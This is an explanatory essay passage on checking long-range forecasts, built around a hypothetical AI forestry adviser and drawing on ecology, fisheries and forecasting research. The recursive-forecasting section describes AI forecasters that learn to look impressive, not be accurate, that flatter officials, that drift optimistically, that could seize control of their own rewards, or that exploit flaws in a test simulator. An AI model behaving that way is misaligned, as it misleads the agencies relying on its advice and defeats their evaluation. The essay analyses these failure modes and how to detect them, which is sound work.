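*K* = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

revised estimate = forecast + *K* × (observation − forecast)

revised variance = (1 − *K*) × forecast variance.

Suppose the model forecasts 100 living saplings on a test plot with a variance of 400, or a typical error of 20. A forester then counts 120 in drone photographs, with a variance of 100, or a typical error of 10. The observation gets a weight of *K* = 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. The revised estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116, and its variance is 0.2 × 400 = 80, lower than the variance of either the forecast or the count.

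If deer, drought and chance add a variance of 320 over the following year, the next forecast's variance will be 400 again, and another equally good count will bring it back to 80. The agency will always know roughly how many saplings it has, but it may not learn much more about 2066.

The weighting goes wrong if someone understates the measurement error. Suppose the forester reports a variance of 4, forgetting that shrubs look like saplings from the air. *K* rises to 0.99, and the model estimates 119.8 saplings with a supposed variance of 4. The true variance is about 98. The estimate is only a little worse than it could have been, but the model puts its typical error at 2 saplings when it is about 10. If the next count comes with a correct variance of 100, and the year in between added no uncertainty, the model will give that count a weight of 4% instead of 44%, so evidence that could have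 corrected the estimate will barely change it. According to Dietze and colleagues, good estimates of measurement error are the exception in ecology.

### The observatory network's challenge

The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) monitors lakes, forests and other ecosystems across the United States. In an open challenge, anyone can forecast its measurements before it collects them, and software scores the forecasts as the data arrive. The challenge has processed more than 82 million forecasts for 81 sites since 2021, according to *A guided tour through the cyberinfrastructure*.

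*What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* covers the entries for seven lakes in 2023. Participants forecast the surface temperature and the dissolved oxygen for each of the next 30 days. The organisers scored each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − *H*(*y* − *y*_obs))² d*y*

Here *F*(*y*) is the forecast probability of a value of *y* or less, and *H* is 0 below the observed value *y*_obs and 1 above it. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error. For a range, the score improves when the range is both narrow and right.

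The naive baseline was the average for the same date in earlier years. Only 10 of 29 models beat it on temperature, and 6 of 15 on oxygen. The best temperature model, a physical simulation of the lake, beat it by an average of 0.22 °C. Most of the ten successful temperature models no longer beat the baseline beyond some point between 15 and 25 days ahead. Many of the unsuccessful models allowed for uncertainty in the weather forecast but not for their own errors, and half of them were overconfident.

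The ranking of the models also depended on how far ahead they forecast. The physical simulation was the best for the first 16 days. Random Forest, a machine-learning model, was the second worst of the ten successful models at 1 to 4 days but the best at 30 days. Someone who chose a model by its forecasts for the next few days would not have picked the one that was best at 30 days.

More encouragingly for a valley with a changing climate, the models improved most on the baseline in lakes where 2023 differed from earlier years, such as two in North Dakota that were unusually warm in early summer. This was largely because the baseline performed poorly there, but an agency needs something better than a baseline in such years.

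Forests were harder to forecast. In the challenge's first round on spring leaf growth, participants submitted 192,536 predictions of how green the canopy would be at eight sites. *Predicting Spring Phenology in Deciduous Broadleaf Forests* reports that, of 18 models, those based on the historical average for each date had the highest skill. Forecasts were worst around the time the buds opened, just as the canopy was about to change. NEON describes a similar weakness in a tick forecast based only on past tick counts, which did reasonably well where numbers were stable but missed the more drastic changes at other sites.

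Iterative updating can do better than these averages suggest. *Near-term forecasts of NEON lakes reveal gradients of environmental predictability* tested one regularly updated physical model on six lakes, and the model beat a null model up to 35 days ahead. Its typical error grew from 0.60 °C at one day to 2.17 °C at 35. But 35 days is only about a four-hundredth of the time the agency has to wait. The challenge gives researchers a great many scored forecasts, but those in the lake tests all concern processes that act within weeks.

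### When frequent updating makes later forecasts worse

Wander (2024) tested frequent updating on a reservoir in Virginia, using archived weather forecasts to produce a forecast for every day of 2021. The lake model ran in 256 slightly different versions, and each update corrected both the water temperatures and three of the model's parameters. The assumed typical error was 0.75 °C for the model and 0.1 °C for the sensors, so the formula above gives a new reading a weight of at least 98%.

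Four copies of the system took in new readings at different intervals:

| Days ahead | What worked best |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Daily updates |
| 8 to 35 | Weekly updates |
| 19 and beyond | Even monthly updates beat daily ones |

The typical error passed 2 °C at 28 days with daily updates, but stayed below that for all 35 days with the other three schedules. Wander attributes this to overfitting. Daily updates kept adjusting the parameters to the latest readings, which made forecasts more accurate for the next few days and less accurate after that. Never adjusting the parameters was much worse, though. Under daily updating, the average error was 1.95 °C with adjustment and 3.12 °C without.

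The sensor readings also became less informative the further ahead the model forecast. In surface forecasts ten days ahead, uncertainty about the starting temperature made up less than 1% of the total uncertainty, whichever schedule the system followed.

An AI adviser that updated its assessment of oak after every summer could make the same mistake on a longer scale, by treating one wet year as evidence about the species. The agency can guard against this by choosing the updating schedule that forecasts best at the longest horizon it can score, even if another schedule predicts the next year better.

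### Rival models that agree for decades

Models can make the same short-term forecasts but different long-term ones. Dietze and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting with more than one model, and describe methods that give more weight to those that predict well. But an observation cannot change the odds between two models that assigned it the same probability.

The two oak models that made the same predictions for summers up to 20 °C are an extreme case. Thirty updates in cool summers would not show which is right. For a summer of 23 °C, the first model predicted 80% survival and the second 20%, so finding 16 of 20 oaks alive after one such summer would practically rule out the second model.

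The number of updates matters less than whether the conditions on which the models disagree have occurred yet. If the models disagree about very hot summers and the first one comes in 2031, iterative updating could save the agency 35 years of waiting. But counting saplings every week will not help if the models disagree only about how 30-year-old trees respond to a pest.

### Recursive forecasting

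Iterative updating assumes that each forecast is the best the model can produce, which may be false when an AI adviser forecasts distant events. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun imagines a model in 2032 that forecasts the next few weeks superbly. Its forecast of an election three months away comes with even more polished reasoning but turns out to be poor. During training, developers could check forecasts against outcomes only when the outcomes were known within about a month. A reward model scored longer-range forecasts immediately, so the AI learned to make those forecasts impressive rather than accurate.

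Arun proposes to replace the long forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, it would look like this:

| Date | What the model has to predict | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September | Its answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What it will say on 7 October | Its answer on 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win | The election result |

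Each reward arrives about a month after the answer, soon enough to influence a model that optimizes only for near-term rewards.

The model could not earn these rewards by repeating an arbitrary number, because the last forecast is scored against the actual result. Its best answer in October is its honest probability, so its best answer in September is a prediction of that probability. Suppose that in September a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and a debate will either raise this to 70% or lower it to 50%, with equal chances. If the reward depends on the squared difference between one forecast and the next, the best September answer is the average of 70% and 50%, which is 60%, the same as the honest forecast. The same argument applies to August.

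The idea resembles temporal-difference learning, an established method of reinforcement learning that moves each prediction towards the one after it:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the prediction in situation *s*, and *s*′ is the next situation. *r* is any reward received on the way, *γ* is the discount for later rewards, and *α* sets how far one update moves the prediction. In the election example, no reward arrives until the result, so *r* = 0 before then, and nothing is discounted, so *γ* = 1. The bracket is then just the difference between one forecast and the next. If the model forecasts 60% in August and 55% in September, and *α* is 0.1, training moves its August forecast to 59.5%.

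Temporal-difference learning normally teaches a system to predict. Arun mainly wants to draw out the forecasting skill a model already has, by explaining to it how the scheme works and why honest forecasts earn the most reward. The method might therefore work before any training. But the proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't show whether real models would respond as Arun predicts. The method would not help with a model that aims to please its reader rather than to earn rewards.

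Recursive forecasting also requires that the final measurement be sound, since tampering with it would undermine the whole chain, and that the forecast not influence the outcome much. Arun also warns against training another system to obtain favourable recursive forecasts. For example, an agency might be tempted to reward an adviser for proposing planting plans that the forecaster predicts will succeed. The adviser could then learn to propose plans that will make the final measurement look good, whatever happens to the forest.

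### Forty steps to 2066

For the slope, a chain of yearly forecasts starting in 2026 would have 40 links. People would score each of the first 39 forecasts against the following year's forecast, and only the last, made in 2065, against the actual forest.

The 2026 model would have to predict that the agency and the developer will keep this up through about 30 model replacements. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to AI systems, which would take time but is feasible. A few missed rewards may not matter much, since a model that might be rewarded still does best by predicting the next forecast. It would do more damage if the 2065 model predicted that an official would reward a confident report instead of measuring the canopy. That model would give the answer the official was likely to approve, and every earlier model would have reason to predict that answer.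 Arun recommends the method mainly for questions that resolve well before AI systems could take control of their own rewards, and few people could promise that a question resolving in 2066 meets that condition.

Small biases can also add up. Arun considers a model that cares about its reward but also slightly prefers to give optimistic answers. Let *m* be the forecast it expects next year and *b* the strength of its optimism. It then chooses the forecast *p* that maximises

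−(*p* − *m*)² + *b* · *p*,

which is *p* = *m* + *b*/2. With *b* = 0.02, each forecast is one percentage point higher than the forecast it expects next. If the honest chance of closed forest is 50% throughout, the model of 2065 says 51%, the model of 2064 expects this and says 52%, and the model of 2026 says 90%. With a logarithmic score instead of a squared one, Arun calculates that the bias would compound exponentially. Plain ignorance does not build up in this way. If the model simply cannot forecast forests well, that weakness affects the last forecast, and the earlier ones inherit it once.

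Arun replies that training would correct the bias. If a forecast of 90% is followed a year later by one of 89%, training penalises the one-point error that year. A longer chain of forecasts allows more bias to build up but also provides more corrections. This seems right, provided there are enough questions. Suppose bias makes forecasts drift by one point a year, and they also move by about five points a year for good reasons. On a single slope, the drift would be invisible for decades. Averaged over 100 independent slopes, the other movements would shrink to about half a point, and the drift would begin to stand out after one year.

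The reply does not cover an error that stays the same from year to year. If every model from 2026 to 2065 gives the oaks an 80% chance when the true figure is 60%, each forecast agrees with the next and training penalises none of them. New evidence, such as young trees dying in 2035, could lower later forecasts, and training would then teach models to anticipate the drop in earlier ones. But as long as the forest shows no sign of trouble, training only compares forecasts with other forecasts.

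### Learning from forests of every age

Temporal-difference learning also suggests a way to use real observations sooner. The agency has only one newly planted slope, but the region has forests of every age. In a single year, foresters can watch 5-year-old stands turn 6, 25-year-old stands turn 26, and 39-year-old stands turn 40. Only the oldest stands show a final outcome, but the method can use that outcome to update predictions for the younger ones.

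The links combine in the same way as the two-part prediction for the new oak variety. One set of records would show how often plots with many seedlings at year 5 are in good condition at year 20. Another would show how often stands in good or poor condition at year 20 become closed forest by year 40. The first set covers 15 years and the second covers 20, and foresters can collect both at the same time on different stands. If each link covered only one year and there were enough stands, foresters could in principle estimate every link from a single year of observations.

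Using this method instead of waiting requires two assumptions much like surrogacy and comparability, on which the surrogate index depends. Stands with shallow roots could look just as good at year 20 and die later, which would break the first assumption. The second is that forests of different ages are comparable, and stands that are 25 years old today may not show how the new forest will develop from 2051 in a valley that is getting drier.

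### Scoring forecasters against each other

Other schemes don't need the final outcome. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Forecasters who can't know the other group's answers, but expect that group to be careful and well informed, can best predict them by making a careful forecast of their own. In an experiment with questions that were soon resolved, people scored this way were about as accurate as those scored against the outcomes.

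Self-resolving prediction markets, which Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, score forecasts against a later forecast instead of the actual outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it closes, it pays most participants according to how close they came to the final forecast. The last forecaster has the most information, having seen all the others' forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honesty is each participant's best strategy if everyone expects the others to be honest too.

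That condition matters. If all the participants expect the others to say 80%, saying 80% pays well whether or not anybody believes it. An honest group can also be wrong together, and the score then punishes the member who is right. Suppose the true chance of closed forest is 60%, the group says 80%, forecaster A agrees with the group, and forecaster B says 60%:

| | Squared distance from the group | Expected Brier score |
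|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A (80%) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Forecaster B (60%) | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Lower is better in both columns, so A wins by the group's standard and B by reality's.

*AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by a hobbyist who builds forecasting bots, discusses a simpler version that scores a bot by how close its forecasts are to the average forecast of a human crowd. This gives immediate feedback, and the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. But no bot can score better than the crowd, and a bot that copied the crowd's forecast would get a perfect score.

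Copies of one AI model share many of their mistakes, so rewarding them for agreeing with each other adds no evidence about the slope. The agency would learn more by scoring the adviser against forecasters who have information the adviser lacks, such as foresters who have walked the slope or a later model with five more years of measurements. Recursive forecasting has an advantage over polling copies because each new forecast can use another year of observations.

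Part of the answer to some questions also becomes known early. The same blog post describes a bot that predicts on 1 September that there will be 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If September alone brings 10,000, the forecast is almost certainly too low. A forecast that no more than 30% of the planted trees will die by 2066 is already wrong if 40% are dead in 2035. This check doesn't depend on other forecasters' opinions, but it works only for quantities that accumulate.

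### What the revisions reveal

If the agency asks every year for the chance of closed forest in 2066, evaluators can test the series of answers long before the outcome, because a rational forecaster's revisions are unpredictable. Its future forecasts can go up or down, but on average they must equal the present one. An adviser that says 60% today but has good reason to think it will say 70% next year should already be saying 70%.

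Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test with two quantities. The uncertainty of a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The movement of a series is the sum of its squared changes. If *p*′ is the next forecast and its average equals *p*, then

average of (*p*′ − *p*)² = average of *p*′² − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − average of *p*′(1 − *p*′).

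In words, the average squared movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. A forecaster should change its mind only as much as it learns.

Suppose an adviser starts at 60%. A seedling count in year 5 will be good or poor with equal chances, and the adviser will then say 80% or 40%. If these forecasts are correct, four things can happen by 2066:

| Count | Closed forest in 2066? | Chance | Forecasts | Total squared movement |
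|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 40% | 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Good | No | 10% | 60%, 80%, 0% | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| Poor | Yes | 20% | 60%, 40%, 100% | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| Poor | No | 30% | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |

Weighted by their chances, the movements average 0.24, which equals the uncertainty at the start (0.6 × 0.4). The agency can apply the test before the outcome is known, because the equality also holds for the first step alone. The seedling count moves the forecast up or down by 20 points, a squared movement of 0.04. Uncertainty then becomes either 0.16 or 0.24, averaging 0.20, so the average fall is also 0.04.

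An adviser whose forecast goes from 60% to 80% and back, twice, has a total movement of 0.16 but is no more certain than when it began. If many of its forecast series look like this, it is overreacting to news or losing earlier information. If its forecasts move too little for the certainty they gain, that suggests the opposite faults, such as underreacting to news or favouring evidence that fits its existing view.

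Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so the measure seems to capture a lasting habit. On a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

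### How many revisions the test needs

A single series of forecasts is rarely enough to show that an adviser forecasts badly. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, and it would take 52 swings of 20 points to exceed that. A series with very little movement is even weaker evidence. Suppose a slope has a 1% yearly risk of severe fire, and so a 67% chance of avoiding one for 40 years. Each year without a fire raises that chance by a little under 1 point, while a fire would reduce it to zero. A good forecaster would therefore report small, steady rises for any slope that has not yet burned, so evaluators have to look at many slopes, including those that burned.

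As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on their standard test only when the total movement across all the series is at least 3. If an adviser forecasts 400 slopes and revises each forecast by about five percentage points a year, the total grows by 400 × 0.05² = 1 a year, so the agency would reach 3 after three years. In practice it would need more, because the test assumes that the series are independent, and one drought can change the forecasts for all the slopes at once.

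An AI model can also give different answers to the same question. Random noise with a variance of *σ*² in each answer adds 2*σ*² to the average movement per revision. If the answers have a standard deviation of about five points, this adds 0.005, as much as a genuine change of seven points. The agency can cut the added movement to a tenth by asking ten times on the same day and averaging the answers.

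Replacing the model can also change the forecast when nothing has happened on the slope. To separate this effect from that of events on the slope, the agency could give the old and new models the same information on the same day. If new models have repeatedly given less favorable forecasts for oak than the models they replaced, the next revision is partly predictable, and the agency has a reason to lower its current estimate without waiting for the next model. It should do this cautiously, since a handful of replacements is a small sample even if each model makes forecasts for many slopes.

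An adviser can pass the test and still be badly wrong. The adviser that passed every consistency check while assuming the last century's climate could also pass this test for years, if it updated flawlessly on that assumption. So could an adviser that ignores the evidence. If it forecasts 60% every year, its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero, so the two match until 2066. The agency can detect this second fault in an afternoon by giving one copy of the adviser an invented report in which nearly all the seedlings survived, giving another copy a report in which half of them died, and checking whether the forecasts differ.

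## Do better forecasts make better advice?

The tests so far mostly score an adviser's forecasts, but the agency needs to know what to plant. The adviser with the better forecasts probably also recommends the better trees more often than not. However, researchers have built simulations in which this pattern fails badly and the manager cannot tell from the forecasts.

### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulates a fishery with five species: striped bass, cormorants, and three competing kinds of river herring that both eat. A manager counts only the bass and the cormorants, and must fix the amount of fishing for bass and for herring at the start. Half of the manager's score depends on the cormorants and a quarter on each of the two catches.

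The manager can choose between two simplified models, which both treat the herring as a single species. Model A gets the food web right. Model B leaves out the fact that bass eat herring and oversimplifies how cormorants depend on them. Boettiger worked out the best fishing policy according to each model and applied it to the simulated fishery:

| | Forecasts | Value of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
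| Model A | Accurate for both bass and cormorants | 38% of the best achievable |
| Model B | Too many bass, too few cormorants, often far off | Almost the best achievable |

Model A's policy caused the steady decline in bass and cormorants that Model A had forecast. A manager who saw the forecast come true would probably conclude that the decline was unavoidable and the model excellent.

Boettiger calls this the forecast trap. Overfitting does not explain it, because the forecasts were made before the observations. Proper scoring rules do not prevent it, because they reward accurate forecasts of whatever happens under the policy in use.

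### Options nobody has tried

Models can predict equally well under the current policy and disagree about policies that nobody has tried. Suppose the agency has always replanted with spruce and has two models of how slopes recover. The numbers are invented and give the chance that a slope becomes closed forest:

| | If the agency plants spruce | If it plants oak and pine | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
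| Soil model | 50% | 40% | Spruce |
| Drought model | 60% | 90% | Oak and pine |
| True chance | 50% | 80% | |

On spruce, the soil model is exactly right and the drought model is 10 points too high, which worsens the drought model's Brier score by 0.01. On oak and pine, the soil model's score would be worse by 0.16 and the drought model's again by only 0.01, but the agency has no oak or pine slopes to score. If it trusts the model with the better record, it will plant more spruce, and each new spruce slope will add to the soil model's good record. If the drought model had also predicted 50% for spruce, the agency could not have distinguished the two models however many spruce slopes it scored.

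*Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* recommends that rival models make clearly different predictions about what an action will do, since there is little practical value in choosing between models that predict the same results. The agency's two models make clearly different predictions only for the trees it does not plant. An evaluator can at least find such disagreements immediately by getting a forecast from each model or AI adviser for every option, not just the one it recommends.

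### Learning that made things worse

Boettiger's other experiment gave the manager more freedom. There was one species of fish, and the manager could set a new catch limit every year after seeing how the stock had changed. An earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), gives the equations. For a stock of size *Y* after fishing, both candidate models predict a yearly growth of

*r* · *Y* · (1 − *Y*/*K*),

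with *r* = 2 and *K* = 16 in Model 1, and *r* = 0.5 and *K* = 10 in Model 2. The simulated fish actually grow by 0.002 · *Y*⁴ · (1 − *Y*/10), apart from random variation. Putting in two stock sizes shows what goes wrong:

| | Growth from a stock of 5 | Growth from a stock of 8 | Stock with the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Simulated fish | 0.6 | 1.6 | 8 |

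Model 2 is much closer to the truth at both sizes. But the best policy is, roughly, to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch whatever it adds, so a manager only has to know that size. Model 1 gets it right, even though it predicts about five times too much growth there. A manager who follows Model 1 leaves 8 units of fish in the water each year and catches about 1.6, while one who follows Model 2 leaves 5 and catches about 0.6.

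Unlike in the spruce example, trying the other policy would not make Model 1 the better forecaster, because its forecasts are worse at every stock size in the table. But it would show the manager that the catch was larger.

Boettiger then let the manager learn, starting from 99% confidence in Model 1. From a stock of 8, Model 1 forecasts 16 for the next year and Model 2 forecasts 8.8, while the simulated stock grows to about 9.6. A single round of updating made the manager nearly certain of Model 2, and from then on the manager overfished. With 42 candidate models covering a wide range of *r* and *K*, the manager again soon dropped Model 1, and again did worse than a manager who never learned.

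The size of the loss is less clear than its direction. Boettiger's 2022 text gives the fishery's value with learning as "-58%" of its value under Model 1 for two models, and "-32%" for 42. These must be losses, because the text describes the 42-model result as slightly better. The 2021 draft gives the two-model result as 31% of the value under Model 1, which would be a loss of 69%. Because the two versions differ, the exact figures deserve little weight.

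Boettiger writes that the manager would see little sign of a flaw in Model 2, but the draft's equations suggest otherwise. At a stock of 5, Model 2 forecasts 6.25 for the next year and the fish reach about 5.6, so its forecasts are about 11% too high on average, year after year. A manager who checked whether the errors all went in the same direction would notice the bias. The 42-model version partly answers this objection, because learning still did harm there even though the manager had other models to switch to.

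More information normally helps a decision maker, or at worst makes no difference. According to the draft, it can lead to worse decisions if the true process is not among the candidate models and some wrong model has the same best policy as the true process. An agency can assume the first condition holds, because no model of a forest is complete.

### How common is the trap?

Boettiger's simulations prove that the trap can occur, since one example is enough. They can't show how often it occurs, as Boettiger acknowledges, because he chose the fish, the candidate models and the goals. Measuring the frequency would require a representative set of real decisions and knowledge of how the rejected policy would have turned out in each.

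Boettiger expects the trap to be more likely in complex systems that people can only partly observe, and where they have few options, which describes most of ecology. Boettiger argues in the draft that when a manager has few possible actions, many wrong models will recommend the right one, including some with poor forecasts. But having few options also makes the best forecaster more likely to recommend the right action, which would make the trap less likely. If the only choices for the slope are spruce or a mix of oak and pine, and one is much better, even a rough model will often pick it.

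Also, few managers would keep Model 1, whatever policy it recommends, because it predicts five times too much growth. The trap seems most worrying when rival models forecast about equally well but recommend different policies, because a small difference in score then determines which policy is chosen.

Boettiger suggests that managers could consider a broader set of models, try actions that none of the models recommends, or look for policies that do acceptably under many models instead of best under one. They could also do without forecasts, for example by raising the catch slightly whenever the fish stock has grown and lowering it otherwise. This rule works for many different growth curves, though it is not optimal.

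### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Dietze and colleagues report that managers' actions can make a forecast wrong. Acting on a forecast can also make it accurate, a more troubling problem that can arise in medicine. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, whose forecasts are better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped.

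With invented survival rates and equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the result looks like this:

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

The AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, rises because more of the patients with poor forecasts now die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was improving.

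Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at 40% happen 40% of the time. Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the 40% forecast is now followed by 20% survival, but not whether the change was good. If the hospital had started by treating nobody, and a forecast of 20% had persuaded it to treat the patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival would have risen to 40% and the forecast would have been just as wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after people start to act on it, it has not been useful for their decisions, because either they treat everyone as before or the changes in treatment make no difference. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, but the point about calibration applies much more widely.

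The same could happen on the slope. If an adviser forecasts that the trees on the northern half will probably die, the agency may spend its fencing budget on the southern half, and deer will then eat the northern trees. The forecast would then score well, even though fences might have saved those trees.

Using several models does not remove the problem. *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (Cho and Kasa, 2020) studies a decision maker who mixes two models of asset prices, one of which assumes that the market's underlying workings keep changing. Those workings are in fact constant, but the forecasts affect prices, and this can make the assumption of change appear correct.

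An AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy also has an incentive to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts, whether or not anyone benefits. Arun imagines several AI companies asking an AI system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't risk being slow alone, and speeds up, which makes the forecast true.

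van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomised trial the best remedy. Some doctors, chosen at random, receive the model's predictions and others do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. A forestry authority could do the same with districts, giving half of them access to the AI adviser, although it would have to rely on early signs for the first few decades. Simply comparing results before and after the adviser arrives is weaker, because budgets and weather change too.

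Another remedy is to forecast the result of each possible action separately. "If we fence the northern half, 60% of the trees will survive; if we don't, 20%" shows the agency that it has a choice, which "20%" alone would hide. Arun mentions related ideas for AI systems, such as asking for a forecast of a world in which nobody uses the forecaster, or building a model that ignores its own influence on other people's behaviour, but notes that these have their own problems. The agency can also keep pure forecasts from the people who manage the slope, but it can't do that with advice, which is useless unless somebody acts on it.

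### Testing the policy instead of the forecast

Fishery scientists have a method that judges a policy by its results in many simulated worlds. They call it management strategy evaluation. The "strategy" is a complete rule: which data to collect, how to analyse them, and how to turn the analysis into a catch limit. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, describe seven steps:

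1. Decision makers say what they want, and analysts turn it into numbers, such as at most a 5% chance each year that the stock falls below a fifth of its unfished size.
2. The analysts list what they are unsure about, including the biology, the environment and whether boats will respect the limits.
3. They build several simulated worlds that differ on these points. Each contains the fish, the boats and the errors that people make when they collect data.
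4. They fit each world to real data as far as possible.
5. The decision makers choose rules that they could realistically apply.
6. The analysts run every rule in every world. Each simulated year, the world produces imperfect data, the rule uses only those data to set a catch limit, and the fish respond.
7. Everyone compares the results, including the trade-offs between goals.

In the sixth step, the rule has to correct its own mistakes. If it allows too much fishing, later data will show fewer fish, and a good rule will lower the limit. Punt and colleagues point out that a simulation with a fixed catch leaves out these corrections and so overestimates the risk.

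Applied to Boettiger's single-species fishery, the method would compare rules rather than models. This table uses the growth figures above and shows each rule's yearly catch as a share of the best possible in that world:

| Simulated world | Leave 5 units of fish | Leave 8 units of fish |
|---|---|---|
| Fish grow as in Model 1 | 86% | 100% |
| Fish grow as in Model 2 | 100% | 64% |
| Fish grow as they really do | 38% | 100% |

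Suppose the manager wants the rule with the better worst case. If the tests include only the first two worlds, the manager would choose to leave 5 units, which has a worst case of 86% against 64% for the other rule, and would still overfish. Adding the third world lowers the worst case for leaving 5 units to 38%, so the manager would choose the other rule. Testing policies therefore avoids the trap only if at least one simulated world resembles the real one in the respect that matters. Punt and colleagues recommend including a range of possibilities wide enough that later data will usually narrow it rather than widen it, but admit that analysts can seldom come close to covering everything relevant. They also warn that a badly conducted evaluation can be less useful than traditional advice based on a single best assessment.

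### The recovery of southern bluefin tuna

For about 15 years, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has set catch limits with a rule tested in this way. The commission adopted the rule in 2011 to rebuild a badly depleted stock, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. It replaced the rule in 2019, after the aerial survey of young fish that the rule needed had ended.

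The CCSBT aims for a 50% chance that by 2035 the stock's capacity to reproduce will exceed 30% of its original level. Scientists estimated that capacity at 23% in 2023 and 28% in 2026. The CCSBT now expects to meet the target by 2028, seven years early. For 2027 to 2029 the rule allows a yearly catch of 23,647 tonnes. This is 3,000 tonnes more than before, the largest increase the rule permits.

The commission also has a procedure for overriding the rule. According to CSIRO (2025), a report from Australia's national science agency, scientists look for "exceptional circumstances", in which the fish, the fishery or the data differ substantially from the simulated conditions, and then judge how serious they are. In 2026 they identified one such circumstance, an unusually high catch rate for 2025. They considered the risk low because the rate pointed to more fish rather than fewer, and they left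 the limit unchanged.

*Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (Mongabay, 2025) quotes a fisheries officer at the Pew Charitable Trusts who calls the procedure the "gold standard" for tuna. The recovery is good evidence that a rule chosen in simulation can work at sea, but weaker evidence that the simulations were necessary, because we can't know how the stock would have done under another rule that also limited fishing. The estimates are also uncertain, ranging from 21% to 29% for 2023 and from 21% to 37% for 2026, and the species was still listed as endangered in late 2025.

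Waiting for results was harder with bowhead whales, which can live for more than a century. The International Whaling Commission therefore judged rules for limiting Indigenous hunts partly by the state of the simulated population after 100 years. Several teams competed to design the best rule, and the commission adopted an average of the best two. According to Punt and colleagues, the work began in 1995 and the commission adopted the rule in 2003.

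### Could evaluators test an AI adviser like this?

In principle the method suits AI advice, because evaluators can apply it without knowing how the adviser reached its recommendation. The agency would have to ask for a rule instead of a single choice. Instead of "plant oak and pine", the adviser might recommend "plant oak and pine, count the seedlings in year 5, replant with pine wherever fewer than half survive, and thin in year 20 unless the last three summers were dry". Evaluators could then test this rule and a few alternatives, including the agency's usual spruce, in a thousand simulated valleys for 40 years each.

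They could also put the adviser into the simulation and ask it for a decision every five years. That would take 8,000 decisions for a thousand valleys, which is feasible for an AI system and impossible for a forester. But the results would be of little use for judging the models that later replace the adviser. A written rule stays the same, so its test results remain relevant for as long as the agency follows it.

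A single agency is unlikely to build the simulated valleys before the planting season, given that the whale rule took eight years. A national forestry service or a group of universities could build one collection and use it for many recommendations. Punt and colleagues want decision makers and the people affected to choose the goals, and scientists to settle the scientific questions. There is also precedent for outside checks. *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* describes how the US National Marine Fisheries Service has a panel of independent experts make the final decision on whether a model is fit for use.

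The adviser's developer should not be the only one building the simulated valleys used to test the adviser, and the adviser should not see them beforehand. Otherwise the adviser could find a plan that exploits a flaw in the simulation, much as a plan with the highest surrogate index scores that high partly because of error.

### When the adviser and the simulator share an error

An AI system could write the simulator in days, which would solve the problem of cost, but the simulator might share the adviser's mistakes. If both assume that oak copes well with summers of 23 °C, oak will do well in all thousand valleys, and the agency's thousand results won't test that assumption. As with hindsight simulation, the test can remove the effect of persuasive wording and still pass on the simulator's mistakes.

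Human experts have made errors of this kind. From 1998 to 2012, US managers set the yearly limit for Pacific sardine with the formula

limit = (biomass − 150,000 tonnes) × fraction × 0.87,

up to a maximum of 200,000 tonnes. The 0.87 is the share of the fish in US waters. The fraction varied between 5% and 15% with the water temperature at a pier in La Jolla, California, because sardines seemed to reproduce better in some temperatures than in others. For a biomass of one million tonnes, the temperature alone could move the limit from about 37,000 to 111,000 tonnes.

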